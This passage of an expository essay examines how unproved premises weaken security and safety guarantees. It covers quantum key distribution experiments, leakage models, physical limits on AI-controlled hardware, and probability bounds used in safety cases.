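Hoi-Kwong Lo, Marcos Curty and Bing Qi had already proposed a better repair in 2012. Their scheme, measurement-device-independent QKD, makes no assumptions about the detectors. Alice and Bob both send photons to a station between them, which may belong to Carol. The station measures the two photons together and announces only whether their bits are the same or different. If Alice sent 1 and Bob sent 0, an honest station announces "different", and Bob flips his bit. Someone who hears the announcement still does not know whether Alice's bit was 0 or 1. If Carol lies or measures the photons separately, Alice and Bob find errors when they compare a sample of their bits.

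This design was at first extremely slow over long distances. A 2016 experiment over 404 kilometres of fibre produced 0.00032 secret bits per second, or one bit every 52 minutes. Twin-field QKD, a later design that also needs no trust in the detectors, has a key rate that falls more slowly with distance. In 2023 it reached 1,002 kilometres at 0.0034 bits per second, or about 21 hours for a 256-bit key. Over 202 kilometres the same system produced about 47,000 bits per second.

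The light sources remain in W, and in 2019 Huang and colleagues showed that light from outside can change what a source emits. Device-independent QKD also removes the premise about the sources. Alice and Bob don't need to know how their devices work, and could even have bought them from Carol, because they test the devices with a kind of quiz.

In each round, the two devices each receive a random question, 0 or 1, and answer 0 or 1 without communicating. They win if their answers match, except when both questions are 1, when their answers must differ. Devices whose answers were prepared in advance can win at most 75 per cent of the time. Devices that share entangled particles, whose measurements are linked in a way that only quantum physics allows, can win about 85 per cent of the time. A score well above 75 per cent therefore shows that nobody could have known all the answers beforehand,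 and the proof converts the score into a limit on what Carol knows.

In a 2022 experiment at Oxford, David Nadlinger and colleagues used two trapped ions about two metres apart. They achieved a score of about 83.5 per cent and produced 95,628 secret bits in eight hours, or roughly three a second. A Munich team reported a score of about 82 per cent with atoms 400 metres apart but collected too little data to extract a key. In February 2026 researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China extended the distance to 11 kilometres of fibre. They took 624 hours to collect enough data for about 134,000 secret bits, or one every 17 seconds. At 100 kilometres, the quality was good enough to produce a key in principle, given far more data.

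These experiments do not refute Smith or Fetzer. Nobody deduced that the devices were sound; Alice and Bob inferred it from statistics, using further premises. The questions have to be random, and the devices must not secretly communicate or send their answers out of the building. The ordinary computers that process the results have to be honest as well. In 2013 Jonathan Barrett, Roger Colbeck and Adrian Kent showed that a malicious device could store one day's key and leak it through the public messages of a later session. Alice and Bob also have to authenticate each other, and if they do it with digital signatures, a conjecture about a hard problem returns to W. (It has to hold only during the exchange, since breaking the signature later does not reveal the key.)

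This is still real progress, because an ordinary customer can check a score, but not whether a detector counts photons as the manual describes. The remaining premises, about sealed rooms and trustworthy computers, are also familiar, because people who keep secrets need them anyway.

This is not yet a reason for most users to buy the equipment. Long QKD networks usually pass keys through relay stations that hold them in readable form. The 2,000-kilometre line between Beijing and Shanghai has 32 of these stations, and its users have to trust whoever guards them, just as enclave users have to trust whoever guards the data centre. The US National Security Agency advises against QKD for national security systems. Its reasons include the relays, the need for special equipment and the ease of disrupting the link.

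### Axioms for leaky machines

Another approach is to describe the physical weakness mathematically and include it in the proof. Traditional cryptography treats a computer as a sealed box that shows the adversary only its inputs and outputs. Real computers also give off heat, radio waves and sound, and use varying amounts of power, which can reveal something about a secret key. Silvio Micali and Leonid Reyzin tried to account for all such leakage at once in *Physically Observable Cryptography* (2004). They started from five axioms:

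- Computation leaks information, and nothing else does.
- The same computation leaks different information on different computers.
- What leaks depends on what the adversary chooses to measure.
- Leakage is local: what a step leaks depends only on the part of the machine involved in it.
- An adversary could compute whatever leaks from the machine's internal state with reasonable effort.

Some familiar theorems fail under these axioms. In ordinary cryptography, if nobody can predict the next bit of a sequence, nobody can distinguish the sequence from random. On a leaky machine, such a sequence can still be distinguishable. Micali and Reyzin showed which results still hold, and others used their first axiom to design ciphers that remain provably secure while leaking a little information at every step.

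In 2008 J. Alex Halderman and colleagues at Princeton challenged the first axiom by showing that ordinary memory chips keep their contents for seconds or longer after losing power, so a key can leak from memory that is computing nothing. Cryptographers responded with models that replaced the axiom with a different premise, that anything in memory may leak as long as the total stays below a fixed number of bits. François-Xavier Standaert, Olivier Pereira and Yu Yu objected in 2013 that such limits are hard for hardware engineers to guarantee, and proposed a premise that a laboratory could test. It held that nobody should be able to distinguish a device's real leakage from a certain simulation of it, but another team did so a year later.

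It is better for a premise to fail this way, because the other team could run the test before anyone had relied on the result. Nobody can run a comparable test of "only computation leaks".

Locality matters for similar reasons. A common defence splits a secret bit into several random bits that give the secret only in combination. Suppose an adversary can guess each piece correctly 60 per cent of the time. With four pieces and independent leaks, the chance of getting the secret right is

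(1 + 0.2⁴) / 2 = 50.08 per cent

which is hardly better than tossing a coin. But if the wires carrying the pieces influence one another electrically, a single measurement may reveal something about the combination, and the calculation no longer applies. Micali and Reyzin's model moved the boundary to a more useful place, since engineers now know which properties of the hardware to measure. But whether a particular chip has them is still an empirical question.

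### Limits that software cannot change

*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) proposes relying on physics more directly, by using hardware that limits an AI-controlled machine's speed, force and reach whatever its software does. Young models this hardware on a circuit breaker, which trips when the current is too high and cannot be "convinced" or "tricked".

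The attraction is easy to see with a robot arm. If its power supply can deliver at most 50 watts, then in half a second the motor can add at most

50 × 0.5 = 25 joules

of energy, even if the software is malicious. Starting from rest, an arm with a mass of 5 kilograms can then reach a speed of about 3.2 metres per second and no more. This calculation needs no premise about the AI. It does need the power limit to work, nobody to have bypassed it, and no compressed spring or raised weight to add energy of its own.

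Limits like this are useful, but they restrict only physical quantities. An arm no stronger than a fingertip cannot crush anyone, but it can press a button that opens a valve. Many AI systems act only through messages, which limits on force and speed do not restrict. Young calls the proposal a conceptual agenda, and it includes no design or proof for the hardware.

Young also argues that limits are needed because no specification can fully capture a concept such as harm. Let H(O) be the uncertainty about whether something is harmful, and let I(O; S) be the amount of it that a specification S removes. (Young writes I for the specification.) The claim is that, whenever H(O) is above zero,

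I(O; S) < H(O)

This is not true of every concept. If O is the result of a coin toss and S records the result, the two sides are equal. Young excludes such cases by assuming that harm is external to the specification. That assumption is plausible, and the argument depends mostly on it. Even so, an incomplete specification can be safe if it errs towards caution, as the rules for the tank did.

Young also shows that checking whether an AI has understood its own instructions consistently is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This result concerns the hardest cases and leaves open how difficult ordinary ones are. The argument for physical limits is stronger without these theorems, because software fails often enough to justify a circuit breaker.

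### When the mathematics fails

In many of the cases so far, the mathematics held while something at the boundary failed. The signatures in the Bybit theft were valid, as was the Nikon camera's signature on the image of the flying pug. These cases are not enough to conclude that the formal part of a guarantee is safe and only the boundary needs watching.

Published proofs can be wrong. Phillip Rogaway's encryption method OCB2 had a security proof from 2004 and became an international standard. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found forgeries that the proof was supposed to rule out, and traced them to a mistake in it. A machine-checked proof would probably have avoided this. But most security proofs in cryptography show only that anyone who can break the scheme can also solve some problem that experts believe to be hard. A proof checker can't confirm that belief, which may be false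 even if the proof is correct.

HAWK was a digital signature scheme that its designers hoped would become a US standard for resisting quantum computers. It relied on hard problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys, so attacking a key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). The review process narrowly succeeded, since nobody had deployed HAWK.

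On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid. Because the algorithms are unnamed, outsiders cannot tell which signed photographs, attestations or chip licences would be affected.

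So an unproved premise can also fail away from the boundary. "Nobody can solve this problem quickly" belongs among the assumptions to the left of the ⊢, next to "nobody can climb over the barrier". The assumption about the problem can also fail more suddenly, because anyone who finds a fast solution can use it from anywhere against every system that relies on the problem, whereas tampering with a server's memory requires reaching that server.

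Engineers can fix a weak algorithm by replacing it with a stronger one, but they cannot change the laws of optics or how executives behave. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own move to the newer standards forward to the first half of 2027. Websites can switch with a software update, but a camera or processor with the signature algorithm built into its chip may need new hardware.

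## How much does an unproved assumption weaken a guarantee?

The premise that nobody can forge a particular digital signature has been in doubt since unnamed cryptographic weaknesses were announced in December 2026, though it may well be true. Most premises are doubtful to some degree, and we can use a little probability theory to work out how much that doubt weakens a guarantee.

### A proved risk of one in a billion

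Let H be the event that a system causes harm, and W the event that all its premises hold. Harm can happen when W is true or when it is false, so

P(H) = P(H | W) × P(W) + P(H | not W) × P(not W)

where the vertical bar means "given that". A proof limits only P(H | W). Usually nobody knows P(H | not W), but no probability is greater than 1, and therefore

P(H) ≤ P(H | W) + P(not W)

Suppose engineers have proved that the risk is one in a billion if the premises hold, and there is a 1 per cent chance that one of them is false. The overall risk is then at most 1.0000001 per cent. Proving a risk of one in a trillion instead would barely change this bound, while halving the chance of a false premise would almost halve it.

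In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) applied this reasoning to calculations about rare catastrophes, such as a particle collider endangering humanity. In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. They suppose that the report's argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get.

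The bound is a worst case because a false premise does not always lead to harm. In their zoo example, a worn damper lets somebody in free only if another visitor is close behind.

### Adding up the doubts

Now suppose that a guarantee has ten premises, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of being false. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one is false is

1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9 per cent

Adding the ten doubts gives 5 per cent. This is slightly more pessimistic, but it holds however the failures are related, because any overlap can only reduce the total.

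Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried both calculations on part of an argument about AI and cyberattacks. The argument concluded that a company could take its AI system offline within a week of a new kind of attack, by detecting the attack within a day, revising its safety argument within five days and switching the system off within one more. These steps and the assumptions behind them made up seven parts. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in every part. With lower figures, chosen for illustration, multiplying the confidence in each part gave about 20 per cent confidence in the conclusion. Adding the doubts gave a total above 100 per cent, which provides no assurance.

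Adding doubts does not assume independence, although Barrett and colleagues write that it does. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, list it as a method with no assumptions about dependence. They also point out that multiplying is exact in this example, even though the steps depend on one another. Each estimate is already conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, since nobody can respond to an undetected attack.

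### A model that may fail at any step

Dalrymple and colleagues use a similar bound for a world model that an AI system relies on repeatedly. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that, according to the model, a plan is safe for n steps. They conclude that the plan is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.905. If each step takes a minute, the AI system has run for less than 17 hours.

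The formula is correct if errors at different steps are independent, or if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. Otherwise it can be too optimistic. Suppose a heater runs for ten minutes, and in one of them, chosen at random, a technician tests it at a power that the model does not allow for. Each minute has a 10 per cent chance of containing the test, so the formula gives a 35 per cent chance of getting through all ten without an error, but the true chance is zero because the test always happens.

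A safer bound is

1 − nε

which needs neither condition. It gives zero for the heater and 0.9 for the run of 1,000 steps.

Over long periods, either bound requires a very good model. At one step a minute, the engineers would need ε below about two in a billion to be 99.9 per cent sure of a year without an error. That rate is about one error in a thousand years, so they could not establish it by watching the heater.

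Many modelling errors do not arise at a steady rate. If the engineers have the heater's maximum power wrong, the model is wrong from the first minute, so counting the premise about heater power once for the whole run is more natural.

### One broken device or all of them

Suppose a company has sold 10,000 devices, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance that somebody will break into it this year. If every device has its own key and a break harms only its owner, the company can expect about ten victims. If all the devices hold the same master key, one break defeats the whole scheme, just as one good copy of a film was enough for everybody. The chance of at least one break is

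1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995 per cent

To keep the risk to the whole scheme below 1 per cent, the company would have to reduce the chance of a break to about one in a million per device.

This calculation treats the breaks as independent, but devices of the same design often have the same flaws. In the extreme case, there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that all 10,000 devices break, and otherwise none do. The average is still ten broken devices a year, but separate keys do little to reduce the chance of losing them all.

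### When the adversary chooses the premise

Probabilities work well for assumptions about worn dampers and icy roads, because relying on such an assumption in a proof doesn't make it more likely to fail. They work less well when there is an adversary, who will look for the weakest assumption.

If a warehouse has ten doors and the guard forgets to lock each one on one night in 200, a burglar who tries a single door at random gets in on 0.5 per cent of nights, and one who tries them all gets in on about 4.9 per cent. But a burglar who can pick the lock on the back door can get in on any night, however careful the guard is.

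Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that methods developed for engineered systems do not generally work for terrorism, because attackers research their options before deciding. If attackers learn that the defenders consider the back door an unlikely target, they have a reason to choose it. Brown and Cox conclude that an estimate of what attackers will do can therefore be less accurate than a random guess.

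Against someone with something to gain, it is often better to ask how much it would cost to make a premise false. If an attacker has to break only one of n premises, and these cost c₁ to cₙ to break, the cost of defeating the guarantee is

min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

so spending money on any premise except the cheapest one to break adds nothing. If the attacker has to break several premises, the costs add up.

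The thief's potential gain also matters. Suppose it costs $5,000 to break into one of the company's devices, and the secret inside is worth $50. A thief would lose $4,950 on each device if the devices had separate keys, but if they shared a master key, the same $5,000 would expose secrets worth $500,000.

Researchers can also test a cost estimate by carrying out the attack and adding up what they spent, as they did with interposers. The total is only an upper limit, since someone else may know a cheaper way, and it can fall quickly. Cost is also a poor guide to what a state will do if it wants something badly enough. Cost estimates don't apply to accidents, so a system that faces both accidents and attackers needs both kinds of estimate.

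### A simple system beside a complicated one

Designers who cannot remove a doubt about one system can sometimes add a second system to which the doubt does not apply. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought they could plausibly claim it was free of faults. It was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The second system is hard-wired and much simpler.

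Experiments with separately developed programs have shown that it is unsafe to multiply their failure rates, because some demands are harder than others and tend to defeat both programs. If two systems each failed once in 1,000 demands, they could therefore fail together more often than once in a million.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to justify multiplying. Instead of asking how often the simple system fails, they ask whether it contains any fault that could ever cause a critical failure. If not, they call it perfect. Let p_A be the probability that the complicated system fails on a given demand, and p_B the probability that the simple one is imperfect. They assume the worst, that an imperfect simple system fails whenever the complicated one does. The probability that both fail is then at most

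p_A × p_B

Multiplying is legitimate here because the simple system either has a fault or does not, whichever demand comes up.

In practice, assessors have to estimate both numbers, and a single mistake may affect both systems. For example, both teams of developers may have misunderstood what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for common causes, which makes the bound approximately

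C + P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates. With C at one in 100,000, P_A at one in 1,000 and P_B at one in 100, the result is two in 100,000. If the engineers improve both systems to one in 10,000, the product falls to one in 100 million, but the total is still just over one in 100,000 because of C. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors not claim a lower figure than that for common causes.

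The simplex design for cars has a similar structure, and there C has to cover icy roads and any sensor that both controllers use.

Proving that the simple system meets its specification makes perfection more likely but does not establish it, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two of its engines stopped because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one judged healthier was in charge. It gave the right commands but had a fault that kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

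Littlewood and Rushby trace the failure to a mistaken idea of what made a fuel computer healthy. The mistake had affected the requirements for both the fuel computers and the warning computer, so checking each component against its own requirements would not have revealed it. They recommend monitoring the claims that the aircraft's safety depends on, such as that each tank has enough fuel.

### Recording and challenging premises

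Engineers usually set out such claims in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces the practice to Britain in the 1970s. A government committee had found that rules prescribing particular precautions encouraged people to comply without thinking and soon went out of date.

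A good safety case also records the reasons it might be wrong. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out one method of writing safety cases, calls these reasons defeaters and records them together with what the engineers did about them. For the zoo turnstile, one entry might look like this:

- **Premise:** at least 750 milliseconds pass between a push and the entry that follows.
- **Evidence:** measurements of a new damper.
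- **Defeater:** dampers wear out.
- **Response:** the zoo tests the damper every month.
- **Remaining doubt:** it may wear out between tests.

Under this method, the conclusion counts as unsupported until someone has refuted each defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt with negligible risk. Small doubts can add up, so Bloomfield and Rushby also count them. They suggest that ten unresolved minor warnings from a code-checking program might be acceptable, but not a hundred.

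Barrett and colleagues recommend having outsiders look for defeaters. They report that an external review of a missile defence system found that it might launch by accident. Someone involved in the review thought the outsiders noticed this because, unlike the developers, they were not inclined to confirm that the system was safe. One question in Barrett and colleagues' checklist for AI developers is whether important words keep the same meaning throughout the argument. Someone asking that question might have noticed the special meaning of "enter" at the zoo.

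### Where do the probabilities come from?

Graydon and Holloway examined 12 techniques for calculating confidence in a safety case and found examples of implausible results from nine of them. With one technique, when they cut confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90 to 86 per cent.

They also object to the inputs because they found no trustworthy source for how strongly a given kind of evidence supports a given claim. Analysts therefore have to use their own judgement, and readers may then trust the result too much because it looks precise.

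Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they check an argument's logic before calculating anything, and would reject a case whose list of hazards was almost certainly incomplete. This answers the counterexample, but their inputs are still subjective, as they acknowledge. They no longer recommend simple multiplication or addition as a general way to score safety cases, partly because the resulting confidence is always very low. A case that lists 20 premises scores worse than one that lists five and leaves the rest unstated, even if the systems are identical, which is a good reason not to rank safety cases by such scores. The bound is still valid, but it has to include the unstated premises too.

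Barrett and colleagues suggest using language models in place of the experts, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce. But Graydon and Holloway had already pointed out that a technique can be perfectly repeatable without measuring anything, for example if it always reports "medium confidence".

Avoiding numbers does not remove the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, people understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to its failure. They also give the Challenger space shuttle disaster as an example of harm from numbers, because managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious doubts about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

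How much a guess matters depends on the decision. If the proved risk is one in a billion and the doubt about a sensor is between 0.1 and 1 per cent, the engineers should work on the sensor, wherever in that range the true figure lies. But if they want to tell a regulator that the total risk is below one in a million, they need far better evidence about the sensor than a guess.
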